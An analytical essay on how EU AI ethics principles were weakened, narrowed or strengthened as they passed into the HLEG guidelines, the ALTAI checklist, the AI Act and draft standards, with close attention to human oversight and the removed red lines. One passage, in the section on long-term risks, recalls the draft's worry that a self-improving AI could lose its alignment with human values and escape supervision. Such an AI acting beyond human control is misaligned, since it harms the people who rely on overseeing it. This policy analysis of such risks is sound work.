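# What gets dropped when AI principles are turned into assessment checklists

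## From principles to checklists: the texts and how to compare them

An AI principle is a general statement of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as treating people fairly or staying under human control. Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have written many documents setting out such principles since the mid-2010s. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) cites an inventory by the research group AlgorithmWatch that held more than 160 of these documents in 2020.

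AI principles don't include a way to check whether someone is following them. Anyone who wants to act on a principle, or wants others to, has to rewrite it as something an organisation can do, answer, measure or have checked. This rewriting is called operationalization, and its products include questionnaires, scoring tools, technical standards, audits and laws. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) sorted 121 attempts to put AI principles into effect and found 28 pieces of software and 26 sets of guidelines, but only 8 standards and 6 checklists. Half of the 121 fell into categories they considered still fairly abstract.

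Attrition is the loss of scope, force or precision as a commitment passes from one text to the next. The commitment may come to cover fewer systems, "must" may become "should", or the wording may become vague. Commitments also gain in these respects, sometimes in the same rewriting. The European Union has a long record of both, because the same commitments went from an expert group's guidelines (2019) to a questionnaire (2020), a law (2024) and draft technical standards (2026).

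### Human oversight, from principle to test

In 2018 the European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which had 52 members. The ethics guidelines it presented on 8 April 2019 called for human oversight, among other things. The summary on the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page states that "proper oversight mechanisms need to be ensured" and gives three approaches that can achieve this. With a human in the loop, a person can step in at every decision. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during design and then monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it.

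Nobody can check a particular product against a principle that only calls for human oversight. A bank whose manager glances at a dashboard once a month could claim to meet it, and so could a hospital where a doctor signs off every result.

The same guidelines included a first assessment list, the pilot list, which the HLEG had organisations try out that year. One question was whether the organisation had ensured "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation". A follow-up question was whether the procedure ended the whole process, ended part of it or handed control to a person. A reader of a completed list learns that somebody answered yes, and perhaps what kind of procedure exists, but not whether the button works or whether the person beside it would know when to press it.

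Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI law, retains the stop button. It applies to high-risk AI systems, those in uses such as hiring or credit scoring for which the Act sets detailed duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must build it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, though an inspector would struggle to establish whether they are aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard that duty is to enforce, and how unevenly the Act splits responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers,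 the organisations that use the systems.

One paragraph of Article 14 is much more concrete. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check this by counting the confirmations. But the same paragraph lifts the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so the most checkable duty in the article has an exemption for some of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

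Technical detail comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the committee's draft on human oversight as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has separate clauses on reaction times, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, awareness of automation bias, and testing for that bias. It also sets functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. A reader can use a standard this detailed to check a product function by function and mark what is missing. The wording may still change, since DIN took public comments until 7 October 2026.

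An auditor's tests depend on the evidence the auditor will accept. Under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, much of that evidence is written documentation. The assessor looks for a written process for supervising the application, documentation that teaches users to recognise errors and respond to them, and a description of the skills that supervisors need. Langer and colleagues describe a more demanding test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while investigators record whether they spot the faulty outputs, step in when they should, and choose the right decisions to override. Investigators could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining an output, to see which helps overseers more.

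Only a test like that lets a reader verify that the oversight works. Readers have reason to check, because the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), says that just adding a human to the process is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. But such tests take a lot of work. They require people trained in running experiments, results from a hospital may not hold in a hiring office, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

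### The seven requirements

Human oversight is half of one requirement on the HLEG's list. The group set seven, which later EU texts keep coming back to:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own, and humans oversee the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, and there is a fallback plan for when it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations protect personal data, look after its quality and control who has access to it.
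- Transparency: organisations can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know that they are dealing with an AI and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to disabled people and involve those with a stake in it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, future generations included, and its makers consider its effects on society, the environment and other living beings.
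- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

Some of these requirements are easier to test than others. Accuracy can be measured with a number, but fairness has several measures. Langer and colleagues point out that its definitions cannot all hold at once, so whoever writes a fairness test has to choose among them. The requirements also overlap. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, trained people to sort ethical problems under the seven headings, and participants in early pilots had trouble doing it. A concern about automated reporting in healthcare, for example, can fall under oversight or robustness. Headings are therefore a poor guide for comparing texts, because a commitment missing from the transparency section may appear under accountability.

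### Who checks the answer

In a self-assessment, an organisation answers questions about its own system, usually with no outside check. The questions can be very plain. The first one in the British government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, is whether the organisation keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses, and a user who answers "no" moves on to the next section. ALTAI, the HLEG's final assessment list of July 2020, is also available as a web tool. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the organisation rates its own adherence to the seven requirements and receives a chart and some recommendations, which are confidential to it. The HLEG's members do not guarantee that a system assessed this way complies. Legislation has not ended the use of self-assessment. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, includes a self-assessment questionnaire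 in its guide to human oversight.

Under the AI Act, self-checking can have legal weight. In a procedure called internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps. In the 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this procedure applies to seven of the eight areas of high-risk use that the Act lists. No outside assessor takes part, although public authorities can investigate afterwards.

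In certification, an outsider issues a certificate. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes the AI Act's version, in which a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. A certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. Some are based on a management-system standard, which sets requirements for an organisation's procedures, so they give a buyer little information about how any given product behaves.

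"Audit" is the loosest of these words. An auditor examines a system, or the records about it, against stated criteria. The auditor may be an employee or an outsider, and the word does not specify who chose the criteria, who pays, or whether the public sees the result.

A harmonised standard supplies the criteria for an assessment, but the provider may still carry out the assessment itself. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) reports that EU legislators deliberately left the high-risk requirements abstract and relied on standards to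 make them more prescriptive. The people who write standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice.

### What can happen to a commitment between two texts

Suppose an early text contains this commitment: "Anyone refused a loan by an AI system must receive an explanation they can understand." A later text can treat it in seven ways.

| Change | Invented later text |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Lenders must explain every AI refusal in terms the applicant can understand." |
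| Narrowed | "Lenders must explain AI refusals of mortgages." |
| Moved to a preamble | The introduction mentions the value of explanations; the numbered rules contain no such duty. |
| Made optional | "Lenders are encouraged to explain AI refusals." |
| Replaced by a proxy measure | "Refusal letters must reach a readability score of 60." |
| Dropped | The text has rules on lending and nothing on explanations. |
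| Strengthened | "Lenders must explain AI refusals within ten days, and applicants may appeal." |

Several of these can happen at once. The HLEG's stop-button question narrowed human oversight to a single device, which gave an outsider something to look for. A proxy is harmless until an organisation can improve the measure without improving the thing it stands for. For example, a refusal letter can be very readable and still give a false reason.

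Moving a commitment to a preamble matters because the preamble of an EU law helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own. The AI Act, for example, recalls the HLEG's seven principles in its preamble and describes them as non-binding.

The term "dropped" needs the most care, because a commitment missing from a checklist still stands in the guidelines behind it, and drafters may have put it in a related document. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE expected the coming standard EN 18229-1 to cover human oversight (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, 2026). By August, oversight had its own draft, part 3 of the series. Someone who had searched only part 1 would have wrongly reported that oversight had been dropped.

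### What counts as evidence of a cause

Comparing two texts shows that the wording changed, but finding out who changed it, or why, requires other records. Successive drafts show when a change was made, which rules out anyone who spoke up only afterwards. Published comments show who asked for it. Minutes are more useful still if they record the argument and the decision. Members' own accounts can supply reasons that nobody wrote down at the time, but members forget things and have reputations to protect. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is one such account, by the coordinator of the HLEG's work, who was close to the events but not neutral about them.

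A change that suits a party does not prove that the party caused it. Suppose a trade association asks for the deletion of a duty and the next draft lacks it. The association may have persuaded the drafters, but their lawyers may also have found the same duty in another law, a consumer group may have wanted the weak wording out, or the drafters may have been cutting every chapter by a third. To call the association the cause, a researcher needs a request that predates the change, some sign that it reached the drafters, and some sign that they acted on it, such as a minuted decision, a distinctive phrase copied across or a drafter's admission. If the only evidence is the request and the outcome, the association's influence may be plausible but is unproven.

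The HLEG's consultations show that a match between a request and an edit can easily mislead readers about why the edit was made. The group received more than 500 comments on its draft of December 2018. It then collected feedback on the pilot list through a survey, interviews and the AI Alliance, an online forum that the European Commission says has over 4000 members. With so many contributors, almost any edit will match somebody's request. The lack of a recorded request also proves little, since people lobby in unminuted meetings too.

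### The quarrel over checklists

Critics argue that checklists turn ethics into box-ticking, because ethical judgement depends on context and no fixed set of questions can capture it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) gives a small example. It describes an attempt to apply ALTAI to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system. The questions about people forming unhealthy relationships with the system were irrelevant to it. This was more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers' modest remedy was to put the questions about systems that deal directly with people in a separate subsection.

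Morley and colleagues raise a more serious problem with incentives. Developers who choose the tool and set its thresholds can pick the understanding of fairness that suits them. They may also treat the exercise as a one-off, done for compliance and then forgotten, and the false sense of security could leave matters worse than before. In 2021 there was little evidence that any of these tools affected how far anyone could govern an algorithmic system, but this doesn't show that the tools fail.

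Yet the same paper defends the effort to turn principles into practice. Morley and colleagues compare principles to a constitution, which nobody faults for failing to regulate medical appliances, since more specific rules do that. They also argue that medical and research ethics have managed to put their principles into practice. The comparison to a constitution also shows a weakness of AI principles, which are voluntary and lack the courts that usually enforce a constitution.

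The opposing view is that a principle without a test binds nobody. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any implementation could count as compliant, and that an organisation could defend any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one. Prégent and Grinbaum describe a more practical difficulty for engineers, who may know that oversight matters but not what form it should take, who should do it or at what stage. Their own checklist only reminds a group of issues to discuss, and the group decides which of them are serious. Leaving that decision to the group is a fair reply to the worry about judgement, but it does less to address incentives, since people in a training session have no product to get approved.

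The argument for tests applies only to tests that people outside the organisation can see. A confidential self-assessment binds an organisation hardly more than the principle alone did, however good the questions. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. Much then depends on who decides that a result is unclear, because an organisation that wants to pass has a strong incentive to give clear answers.

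## The EU ethics guidelines: the removal of non-negotiable limits

Assessment lists are written on the assumption that an organisation may go ahead with its system if it takes enough care, whereas a red line rules out a use of AI however careful the organisation is. The HLEG originally meant to draw some red lines. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article on AlgorithmWatch's website, report that it gave the job to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. The two held several workshops and proposed putting four areas off limits: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and covert AI, meaning systems that pass for human. The guidelines of April 2019 prohibited none of the four. Metzinger says that industry members pushed to remove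 the term "red lines".

### The group and its rules

By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and lobby associations brought the industry total to 26. Only four members were experts in ethics. Ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Metzinger's slides, which are on the European Parliament's website, list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Those figures add up to 52, so he presumably counted the lobby associations under academia or civil society. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, Fanny Hidvegi, who represented the digital rights organisation in the group, complained of a business majority, though 26 is exactly half of 52.

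Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected to the totals and also told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by an employee, by the lobby association DigitalEurope, and by the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. No member was an academic expert on data protection.

Headcounts mattered less in the HLEG because it had to adopt its texts by consensus and would have voted only if consensus failed. Smuha, who coordinated its work, concludes that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. That is fair, but consensus also makes it easier to remove a sentence than to keep it, since a contested sentence needs everyone's acceptance. Members could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. None did, so Metzinger and Pachl both signed a text they later criticised. Its first page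 says that not every member agrees with every statement.

The group also had little time. It first met on 28 June 2018 and had to give the Commission a draft by the end of that year and a final version three months later, while writing a second report.

### The wording in December 2018 and April 2019

The term was already gone from the heading when the public first saw the text. The HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) titles its section on the disputed uses "Critical concerns raised by AI". The public consultation opened with that draft, so public comments cannot explain the heading. Members began the section by admitting that they had not agreed how far the listed uses raised concerns, and asked the public for help.

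Their text under the heading varied in strictness. On covert AI, they came close to a rule, saying that a human "always has to know" whether the other party is a person or a machine, and that developers and deployers must ensure this. But two sentences later they said it could be enough for people to be able to ask and check. On identification, they wanted organisations to assume that a person had not consented, unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly warranted the technology. On weapons, they warned of an uncontrollable arms race and backed a European Parliament resolution of September 2018, but also noted that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage.

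The draft rules out citizen scoring in one passage and only warns against it in another. The chapter's list of fundamental rights states that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Five pages later, under critical concerns, the draft states that large-scale moral scoring by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose. A government could read the second passage as permission to score people for a good enough reason.

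The final version kept the same four uses as critical concerns but moved them. The draft had treated them in its first chapter, with the rights and principles. According to Inside Privacy (2019), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, they ended up in the last section of the last chapter, as examples alongside the opportunities AI offers. Under the final guidelines, organisations that work in these areas should take a proportionate approach and carry out a careful ethical and legal assessment. A company could do all of that for a facial recognition system and then switch it on, so the commitment is much weaker than it was in the draft.

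The April text is stronger than the December draft on conflicts between principles. In the draft, the group had written that there was "no set way" to deal with them. After commenters asked for guidance, the group added, in wording quoted by Smuha, that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's complaint to Klöver and Fanta that the document had no non-negotiable principles left is therefore too strong, and his slides concede that situations with no acceptable trade-off can arise. But the list of forbidden uses was gone. A developer of citizen-scoring software could have checked its product against that list, whereas the trade-off clause leaves a developer with a commercial interest in the product to decide for itself whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

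After commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, a small legal task force reviewed the text, and "lawful" became a separate component of trustworthy AI. The final version also replaced the slogan "made in Europe" with a framework for all AI used in Europe, wherever its makers are. The group had promised that this version would adapt the assessment list to specific uses of AI, but these worked examples were left out. Metzinger counts case studies among the things that were "destroyed", in an op-ed that Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes at length. Smuha, however, writes that the group had planned to try out the list on a few use cases before publishing it but ran out of time, which is why the guidelines came out with only a pilot list.

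### Who took the red lines out

Metzinger blames the many industry representatives in general, while Pachl singles out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope. The association's 65 large corporate members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the text presented AI favorably and that the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, who quote no other industry member, not even Bergmann, who had helped to draw up the red lines.

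Metzinger and Pachl, who both took part in the discussions but came from different organisations, describe the same pressure for the same change. Their accounts are stronger evidence than a lobbying letter followed by an edit that suited the lobbyists. But both were on the losing side, and neither provides minutes or a marked-up draft showing how the group came to give way. Industry members' request for the deletion is well supported, but the claim that it decided the outcome rests on these two accounts.

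In *A human centric approach to AI*, Gry Hasselbalch, a member who co-founded the organisation DataEthics.eu, gives a milder account. She confirms that there was a clash over how to balance risks against opportunities, but finds it very simplistic to describe it as industry against civil society, since each camp had competing interests of its own. She judged the negotiation a success. She notes that the red-line concerns were now "described in very general terms", and argues that mass scoring and autonomous weapons need regulation with an unequivocal message, not just an ethics guideline. A member could thus have accepted weaker wording in a voluntary text while wanting a ban in law, though Hasselbalch does not claim that this was why the wording changed. She also calls for an end to secrecy about how such groups choose their members and negotiate their texts. More openness might make it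 possible to establish why the wording changed.

### The long-term risks

The section on long-term risks lost more than the red lines did, and here the pressure did not come only from industry. The December draft gave three examples of such risks: artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience; artificial moral agents, which would form and act on their own moral judgements; and artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The expert group did not predict any of these. It argued that it made sense to keep them in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty, because the harm could be very high even if the probability was very low. Footnotes explained that conscious machines might suffer on a large scale, and that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in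 carefully.

Members labelled the passage "highly controversial" and asked for the public's views, which were just as divided. Smuha reports that the group was still arguing about it in the last hour of its last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed over whether these examples were such risks. Only a footnote remained, in which some members think the examples could be such risks and "many others consider this unrealistic".

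According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. This is unconfirmed, as the article gives no source for it and includes no comment from either of them. It fits Smuha's recollection that on the most controversial points people often did not divide by stakeholder group. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence ("do good"), which was in the draft but not in the final text. She does not mention the red lines, so her remark does not refute the charge against industry over them. Dignum and Floridi had co-written the framework from which the draft took beneficence, so its removal means they did not simply get their way.

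Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he did not think that was a reason to ignore them. The EU has since accepted part of his view. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI now covers the risk of loss of control.

### What came back as law

On 26 June 2019 the HLEG published its second report, which was addressed to governments and was blunter than the first. It contains 33 recommendations, according to the European Commission's page *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation that Dignum co-founded, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and a call to "define red lines". The term had therefore returned within three months, but the HLEG was now asking others to define the lines. Klöver and Fanta had reported that Pachl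 and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting these proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry would block any talk of prohibition. In Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, Hidvegi faults the report for lacking clarity on safeguards, red lines and enforcement.

Five years later, Article 5 of the AI Act turned some of the proposed red lines into binding prohibitions. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The prohibitions cover some of the proposed red lines much more fully than others.

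Of the limits that were removed, the one on citizen scoring returned most fully in the EU AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if several conditions are met, including that the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that is unrelated to the context the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour. An ordinary credit score can fall outside the ban. But the ban covers companies as well as public authorities, while the flat "never" of December 2018 applied only to governments.

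The proposed ban on facial recognition came back in a much narrower form. Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed ruling out automated identification altogether. The June report recommended ending only "unjustified" biometric tracking. Article 5 forbids the police to identify people remotely in real time in publicly accessible spaces, but permits it for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. The article also prohibits some practices that were not among the four red lines, such as building face databases by indiscriminate scraping and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

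Covert AI came to be regulated through disclosure. The June report recommended requiring deployers to reveal that a system is not human, which JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) describes as mandatory self-identification. Article 50 of the Act, which is separate from the prohibitions, places such a duty on providers. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the system is not human, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime.

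The limit on autonomous weapons did not return. According to COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, the June report had invited scientists to join the debate on a possible moratorium on offensive autonomous weapons. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, its first plan for AI legislation, left weapons out. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but they offered no evidence that it had. The AI Act excludes military systems, which its preamble justifies on the legal ground that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

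The bans in Article 5 resemble the HLEG's June report, but the resemblance is not enough to show that the report led to them. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complain that the Commission wrote the White Paper without the group's direct input and that members had to read about it in the press.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called the whole exercise "ethics washing", which he defines in slides on the European Parliament's site as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This is an accusation about motive, and the weak wording of the guidelines can't prove it. Neither can the five years between the guidelines and the AI Act, since EU laws take a long time anyway.

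Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that nobody had declared a pause on new laws, and that the same experts were calling for binding rules to be explored by June. Hidvegi and her co-author criticise the process, but they argue in Access Now's assessment that the principles should be easier to turn into law later because they rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Metzinger still thought the text was better than anything in China or the United States.

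The most specific evidence of delay is Klöver and Fanta's report that the group paused its discussions of legislation in November 2018. They note that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but they say the group paused the discussions because members feared the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time.

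## The EU assessment list: what changed between the pilot and the final version

Under the April 2019 guidelines, developers judge for themselves whether their system should go ahead. The pilot list at the end of the guidelines gave them questions to work through first. After the trial, the HLEG published a rewritten list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The group widened some commitments, narrowed or deleted others, and moved a few from the questions into introductory paragraphs, which require no answer.

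### The pilot

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Over 300 organisations had expressed interest by the launch, AIhub reported. DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* says that the HLEG published two public questionnaires (one for technical and one for non-technical respondents), opened a section of the AI Alliance forum for examples of good practice, and held fifty in-depth interviews.

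DataEthics writes that the interviews were with "selected companies", but AIhub had described a plan to interview people from both the public and private sectors. "Companies" may just be loose wording, since the HLEG writes of European organisations. In both accounts the interviewees come from organisations that might fill in the list, and neither account mentions interviews with people whom a system might refuse a loan or a job.

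On its website for the final list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the HLEG sums up the feedback in one sentence that names four weak points: how practical the list was to use, what it covered, how it was organised, and how it fitted with rules and good practice that organisations already followed. It says the new list is shorter, with fewer overlaps, more consistent wording and fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation. Users can also skip questions that don't apply, and the list clearly separates legal obligations from recommendations.

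This summary contains no figures, so a reader can't tell how many respondents wanted a shorter list, or whether companies and consumer groups wanted the same things. The Commission's page on the pilot describes the three channels but contains no responses. At least one contribution, a letter from a startup association, is public, but neither website connects any comment to any edit. The HLEG's summary describes only changes meant to make the list easier to use. It doesn't mention that the group added some protections and removed others.

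### Whether the final list is shorter

It is hard to check whether ALTAI is shorter than the pilot list. ALTAI's questions are unnumbered and many have sub-questions, while a bullet point in the pilot list may contain two questions. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, the study of the driver-assistance system SMIRK, counts 69 main questions in ALTAI. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, gives a total of 63.

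The lower figure may belong to the pilot list. The hospital paper lists 6 questions in the first block and 12 in the second, while the SMIRK study lists 11 and 21, and that gap looks too wide to come from different ways of counting. The hospital paper also describes the first block as a check on fundamental rights and includes animal protection among the considerations designers must weigh in the second. Both descriptions fit the pilot list better than ALTAI. If the 63 questions come from the pilot, ALTAI has slightly more main questions, and the HLEG can only have shortened the list by cutting sub-questions and words.

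The number of questions is a poor guide to the work involved. The hospital paper warns that a yes or no is not enough, since designers have to justify choosing one safeguard over another. But a carmaker's supplier may be able to answer several questions at once, and the SMIRK researchers expected safety certification to cover four.

The table below gives the main changes under each requirement, with the number of main questions in ALTAI as the SMIRK study numbers them.

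| Requirement | Main questions in ALTAI | Main changes from the pilot list |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | **Kept:** the stop button. **Strengthened:** a fundamental rights assessment for every system; training for overseers. **Dropped:** what the stop procedure does. |
| Technical robustness and safety | 21 | **Strengthened:** cybersecurity certification; penetration tests; handling of low-confidence results. **Dropped:** harm to animals; holding back a system that others could misuse. |
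| Privacy and data governance | 6 | **Kept:** a way to report privacy problems. **Strengthened:** named duties and rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. |
| Transparency | 5 | **Kept:** telling people that they are dealing with a machine. **Strengthened:** surveying users on whether they understand decisions. **Dropped:** why the organisation uses this system for this task. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | **Strengthened:** consulting affected communities on the definition of fairness. **Narrowed:** who is on the development team. |
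| Societal and environmental well-being | 8 | **Strengthened:** retraining; effects on democracy. **Made optional:** evaluating environmental impact. **Dropped:** job losses; signalling that a system cannot understand or feel. |
| Accountability | 8 | **Strengthened:** independent audits. **Narrowed:** redress; trade-offs. **Moved to a preamble:** identifying the interests at stake. |

Two of the dropped questions were about whether to go ahead with a system. In the robustness section of the pilot list, the HLEG asked about dual use, meaning that others could turn a system to harmful ends, and suggested precautions such as not publishing the research or not deploying the system. ALTAI includes a question on assessing the risk of malicious use but omits that suggestion. In the transparency section, the group asked organisations to assess why they were using this particular system in this area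 and what its business model was. The matching questions in ALTAI are about explaining decisions to users and finding out whether they understood. The guidelines had no red lines, so these were among the few places that prompted a developer to consider stopping.

The question about who builds the system also became weaker. The pilot asked organisations whether their development team was representative of the target users and of the wider population. ALTAI asks whether the team has "engaged with" the people who will use the system or be subject to it, which a team of engineers with the same background could do through a week of user interviews. The question about stakeholders became stronger in one respect, because the HLEG now wants "the widest range" of them to take part. However, it covers participation in design and development, whereas the pilot question covered development and use.

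### Fundamental rights and trade-offs

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines, before a system goes into use, whose rights it could harm and how. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an online ethics guide, reproduces the pilot's question about whether the organisation had carried out a FRIA where there could be a negative impact on fundamental rights. An organisation that saw no such impact could move on without a FRIA, even though the purpose of a FRIA is to find out whether there is one.

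In the final version, the HLEG removed the condition and moved the FRIA to the front. Its page *Fundamental Rights* states that organisations should carry one out before they start on the list, and offers sample questions drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and other European human rights texts. The questions cover discrimination, children's rights, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly, and most have follow-ups. On discrimination, for example, an organisation considers whether it has processes to test for bias during development, deployment and use, and to correct any it finds. On expression and assembly, it considers whether the system could limit people's freedom to voice an opinion, demonstrate peacefully or join a union.

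This is a clear gain in scope and precision, but the samples are only things that a FRIA "could include". None of them deals with the right to a fair trial or an effective remedy, which would matter most for a system used by courts or benefit offices. Another drawback of the FRIA's new position is that ALTAI's web tool has sections only for the seven requirements. Its chart shows the results for those sections, not whether anyone did the FRIA that should have come first. The FRIA gained legal force only later, when the AI Act required some deployers to do one.

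The pilot list had a question on trade-offs under fundamental rights and a separate heading, "Documenting trade-offs", under accountability. The questions under that heading, reproduced in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, covered whether the organisation had a mechanism to identify "relevant interests and values implicated by the AI system" and possible trade-offs between them, how it decided on such trade-offs, and whether it documented the decision.

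ALTAI drops the heading and puts trade-offs in a sub-question, under a question about monitoring the organisation's adherence to ALTAI. The organisation considers whether its monitoring process includes identifying and documenting conflicts between the requirements, or between ethical principles, and explaining the decisions it made. The duty to document remains, and the duty to explain is new, but the question no longer mentions interests. Suppose a hospital picks a more accurate diagnostic system that doctors cannot explain to patients. It can record a conflict between accuracy and transparency, as ALTAI suggests, without recording that the choice disadvantages patients by leaving them without an explanation.

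The HLEG kept the point about interests and values, nearly word for word, in the introduction to ALTAI's questions on risk management. There it also says that organisations should evaluate trade-offs by the risk they pose to fundamental rights. But an organisation filling in the list answers only the questions and may never go back to the introduction.

### Redress and outside audits

Redress had its own heading in the pilot list as well. The HLEG asked whether the organisation had "an adequate set of mechanisms" for redress after any harm or adverse impact, and whether it informed users and third parties of their opportunities to obtain it. ALTAI has a single question on redress, the last on the list. It covers applications that can adversely affect individuals and concerns "redress by design", which means planning from the design stage how to detect and correct the wrong decisions a system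 will make.

Redress by design may catch errors before anyone complains, so it could do more good than a complaints form that nobody reads. But the final version drops the question about informing people, and someone wrongly refused a loan by a system needs to know where to object. It also drops the word "adequate", the kind of adjective the HLEG set out to reduce. The word was vague, but it gave critics grounds to argue that a company's mechanisms were too weak.

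The narrower wording also makes the question easier to dismiss as not applicable. The SMIRK researchers did so for their emergency braking system because the driver remains responsible for the car. They would have found it harder to explain why the pilot question, which applied to "any harm", did not apply to a pedestrian.

ALTAI applies the question about outside audits more widely than the pilot did. In the pilot, the HLEG asked about independent auditing only for applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones. In ALTAI, it asks whether "independent third parties" can audit the system, whatever the application, and the old condition remains only in the introduction. Another question covers external guidance or third-party auditing of ethical concerns, with a follow-up about whether the outsiders stay involved after the development phase.

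The SMIRK researchers thought that the auditing questions mostly repeated the ones on traceability and explainability, and added only a third party's perspective. For anyone outside the company, though, that perspective is the important part. The greater weakness is that an organisation can answer yes to all the auditing questions before any audit has taken place, since they are about what outsiders could do and what the organisation has planned. The HLEG also notes in the introduction that auditability doesn't always require companies to disclose their business models or intellectual property.

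### Animals, the environment and simulated feelings

In the safety part of the pilot list, organisations considered "the potential impact or safety risk to the environment or to animals". The nearest wording in ALTAI's safety questions, "environmental threats", refers to possible threats to the AI system rather than damage the system might do to the environment.

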